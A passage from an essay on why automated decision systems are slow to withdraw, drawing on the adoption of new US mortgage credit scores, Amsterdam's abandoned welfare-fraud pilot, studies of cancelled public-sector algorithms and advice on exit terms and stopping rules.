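Credit scores for American mortgages show how slowly a standard can change even when the government wants it to. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders, have relied on a statistical score called Classic FICO since the late 1990s, according to Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026). Two newer scores, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T, use 24 months of a borrower's behavior, while Classic FICO uses data from a single point in time.

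A 2018 law required the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to create a process for approving other credit scores. The agency began the work in 2020. In July 2025 it announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0, but four months later the two companies were still not accepting it. Inman's *Why Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac Still Won't Accept VantageScore 4.0* (2025) explains that lenders were waiting for tables showing how the new score would affect the price of a loan. They also lacked historical data for FICO 10T.

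On 22 April 2026 the government announced the first new mortgage scores in decades, in FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026). At first, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would accept VantageScore 4.0 only from 21 approved lenders, as MBA Newslink's *FHFA, HUD Announce Next Steps for VantageScore 4.0, FICO 10T Adoption* reports. Other lenders had to continue with Classic FICO, and FICO 10T would follow later, according to Freddie Mac's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative*. At the end of September the two companies removed another obstacle to adopting VantageScore 4.0 when they began pricing loans the same way under it and Classic FICO, according to Certified Credit's *VantageScore 4.0 Updates & Implementation* (2026).

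Much of this delay arose because other institutions had built on the old score. If one lender had switched alone, Fannie Mae could not have priced its loans, and investors could not have compared them with earlier ones. Part of the remedy is to publish FICO 10T scores for mortgages that the two companies acquired between 2013 and 2025, so that investors can see how well borrowers with each score repaid.

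Inman also reports industry concern about FICO's price rises, so lenders were not keeping the old score simply because they liked it. But the delay does not prove that Classic FICO was bad. Some of the eight years went on testing, and a hasty change could have mispriced millions of loans. A choice of scores also does little for a borrower whose credit file contains a false debt, because a different formula would still use the same file.

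### Amsterdam ends its pilot

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, a machine-learning model for detecting welfare fraud, before it became part of ordinary work. The model was trained on past cases and used 15 pieces of data to classify benefit applications as worth investigating or not. The city tried it on real applications from April to July 2023, with staff checking each result. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city would decide after the pilot whether this way of working was better for residents.

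The model showed bias in testing, and the city revised it. Some biases remained in the live pilot, including one against women, and the city dropped the system. This account comes from a Rainforest Journalism Fund web page about an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

Amsterdam could not recover the time and money it had spent on the model, whether or not it continued. Stopping would cause little disruption, because staff were still handling applications and no budget yet depended on the model's savings. The people in charge could therefore end it without a lawsuit or a public scandal. The city had also set out to show that such a model could be fair, which made evidence of unfairness hard to ignore.

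### What studies of cancelled systems can show

Four cases chosen for their contrasts cannot show what usually happens. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) covers 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled, paused or banned. More than half were in policing and justice. Eighteen, mostly facial recognition systems, were banned or put under a moratorium, apparently before any use. Of the other 43, agencies stopped 3 during development, 9 after a pilot and 31 after putting them into use.

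The researchers recorded every reason they found, so one system can count several times:

| Reason for stopping | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action, including bans by city councils | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
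| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The company withdrew the product | 3 |

The most common reason for withdrawal is that the system fails to do what the agency paid for. This fits the deployer's inequality, since the agency has its own motive to drop such a system. Concern about fairness appears less than half as often. Among the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended after a government review or legal challenge, which is consistent with late correction needing outside pressure.

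However, the sample overstates the role of publicity. Redden and colleagues found their cases by asking experts and searching news reports, official documents and websites, because most governments kept no list of the systems they used. A council that quietly ended a disappointing pilot would probably not appear. The study also did not compare the cancelled systems with ones that survived. Journalists had criticised 24 of the 61 cancelled systems, or 39 per cent. If they had criticised the same share of the systems still running, the criticism might have made no difference.

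*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) partly avoids this problem by including systems that critics wanted withdrawn but that might still be running. Its 40 cases suggest that campaigns pass through six phases, sometimes more than once: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Both technical and social features of a system's setting can help or block this process. But every case had critics, so the study does not cover harmful systems that nobody noticed. It is not meant to be comprehensive, and it includes systems that do not rank people, such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted offensive messages.

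The accompanying *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database* records the time from a system's release to the first criticism, and from that criticism to the system's abandonment. These two intervals distinguish slow discovery of a problem from slow response to it. For Robodebt, nearly all the delay was in the response. For a hiring screen, discovery may take longer, and the worst cases would never enter the database.

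### Keeping withdrawal possible

Keeping a manual procedure in working order is probably the most useful thing deployers can do to stop a system from becoming harder to withdraw. For example, the logistics company's recruiters could read 50 of every 1,000 applications without the screen, which would take five hours a round at six minutes each. This would preserve their skill and let the company compare their choices with the screen's. To read all 1,000 without the screen, the company would also need a reserve budget or an agreement with a temporary staffing agency. It could test the manual procedure and the extra capacity by running one round a year with the screen switched off.

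An expiry date makes withdrawal the default. Permission to use the system ends on a set day unless a named person renews it, citing specified evidence. If Robodebt had come up for renewal in early 2017, someone would have had to sign a statement of its legal basis just as the tribunal was rejecting it. That might not have stopped the scheme, since a misleading proposal had already passed through Cabinet. An organisation also can't credibly let permission expire if it has no other way to do the work.

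A customer has the most bargaining power over exit terms before it signs the contract. The logistics company could insist on the right to leave without a fee if the vendor fails to repair a serious error, and to receive its records in a format that other software can read. These terms would cut the cost of stopping in the earlier example from £100,000 to £75,000, though the company would still have to rebuild its recruitment team. Exit terms should also cover past scores and the data behind them, because people may need these to reopen old decisions after the system is withdrawn. However, a contract between one lender and one vendor could not have reduced lenders' wider dependence on Classic FICO.

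Pilots work best with a stopping rule written in advance. The rule should name the measure, the result that would end the project and the person who decides. Pilots also need enough cases to detect bias. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest men and 15 per cent of honest women. A pilot with 200 honest men and 200 honest women would often fail to distinguish this gap from chance, so a finding of no bias might only reflect the small sample. The city would need about 700 of each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap.

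Review by someone outside the project can help a government decide whether to keep a system. The German state of Baden-Württemberg asked for an independent review of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was trying out. Redden and colleagues report that the review informed the state's decision not to adopt the system. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a review of the 2020 exam grades, similarly advises governments to plan regular checks on whether a model will meet its purpose. Ofqual had no time for a live pilot, but the review found that it could have examined more individual results before releasing them.

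### When the replacement is worse

Withdrawing a system can also hurt people. In the Colorado child-protection trial, children did worse when social workers had no score. After Amsterdam ended its pilot, welfare applicants still came under suspicion, and staff, who may have biases of their own, chose whom to investigate.

Taylor made a version of this objection about the exam grades. He told MPs that Ofqual's model had reduced the advantage of private schools and that poorer students did better relative to others under the model than under unadjusted teachers' grades. The committee's chair replied that, according to government figures for grades C and above, the model had lowered poorer students' results by 10.4 per cent and richer students' by 8.3 per cent. Ofqual answered that the final grades mattered more than the size of the adjustment, and that the gaps between groups were close to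 those of earlier years.

Both sets of figures can be correct. If schools had graded poorer students more generously than past results would predict, a model that restored the usual pattern would lower those students' grades more than others'. Whether this was fair depends on whether the schools' grades or the old pattern was closer to what the students deserved, which nobody can know because the exams never took place.

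The objection shows that a deployer should compare a system with what would replace it, and not with perfection. Stopping is worthwhile if

harm from the system − harm from the replacement > cost of stopping

with all three measured over the same period and the harm to affected people counted in full. If a hiring screen wrongly rejects 120 good applicants in a round and recruiters would reject 150, switching it off makes matters worse. A deployer that has never measured its recruiters cannot use this argument, however. It is only guessing that they are worse, and it has an interest in guessing that way.

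Withdrawing Robodebt did not require such a comparison, because the government had no legal right to the debts it was claiming, even if a slower method might have recovered fewer genuine overpayments. In less clear cases, a deployer can often withdraw the most harmful use and keep the rest. The logistics company could stop sending automatic rejections while recruiters continued to use the ranking to decide which applications to read first. That would help Ines only if the recruiters had time to get to her application.
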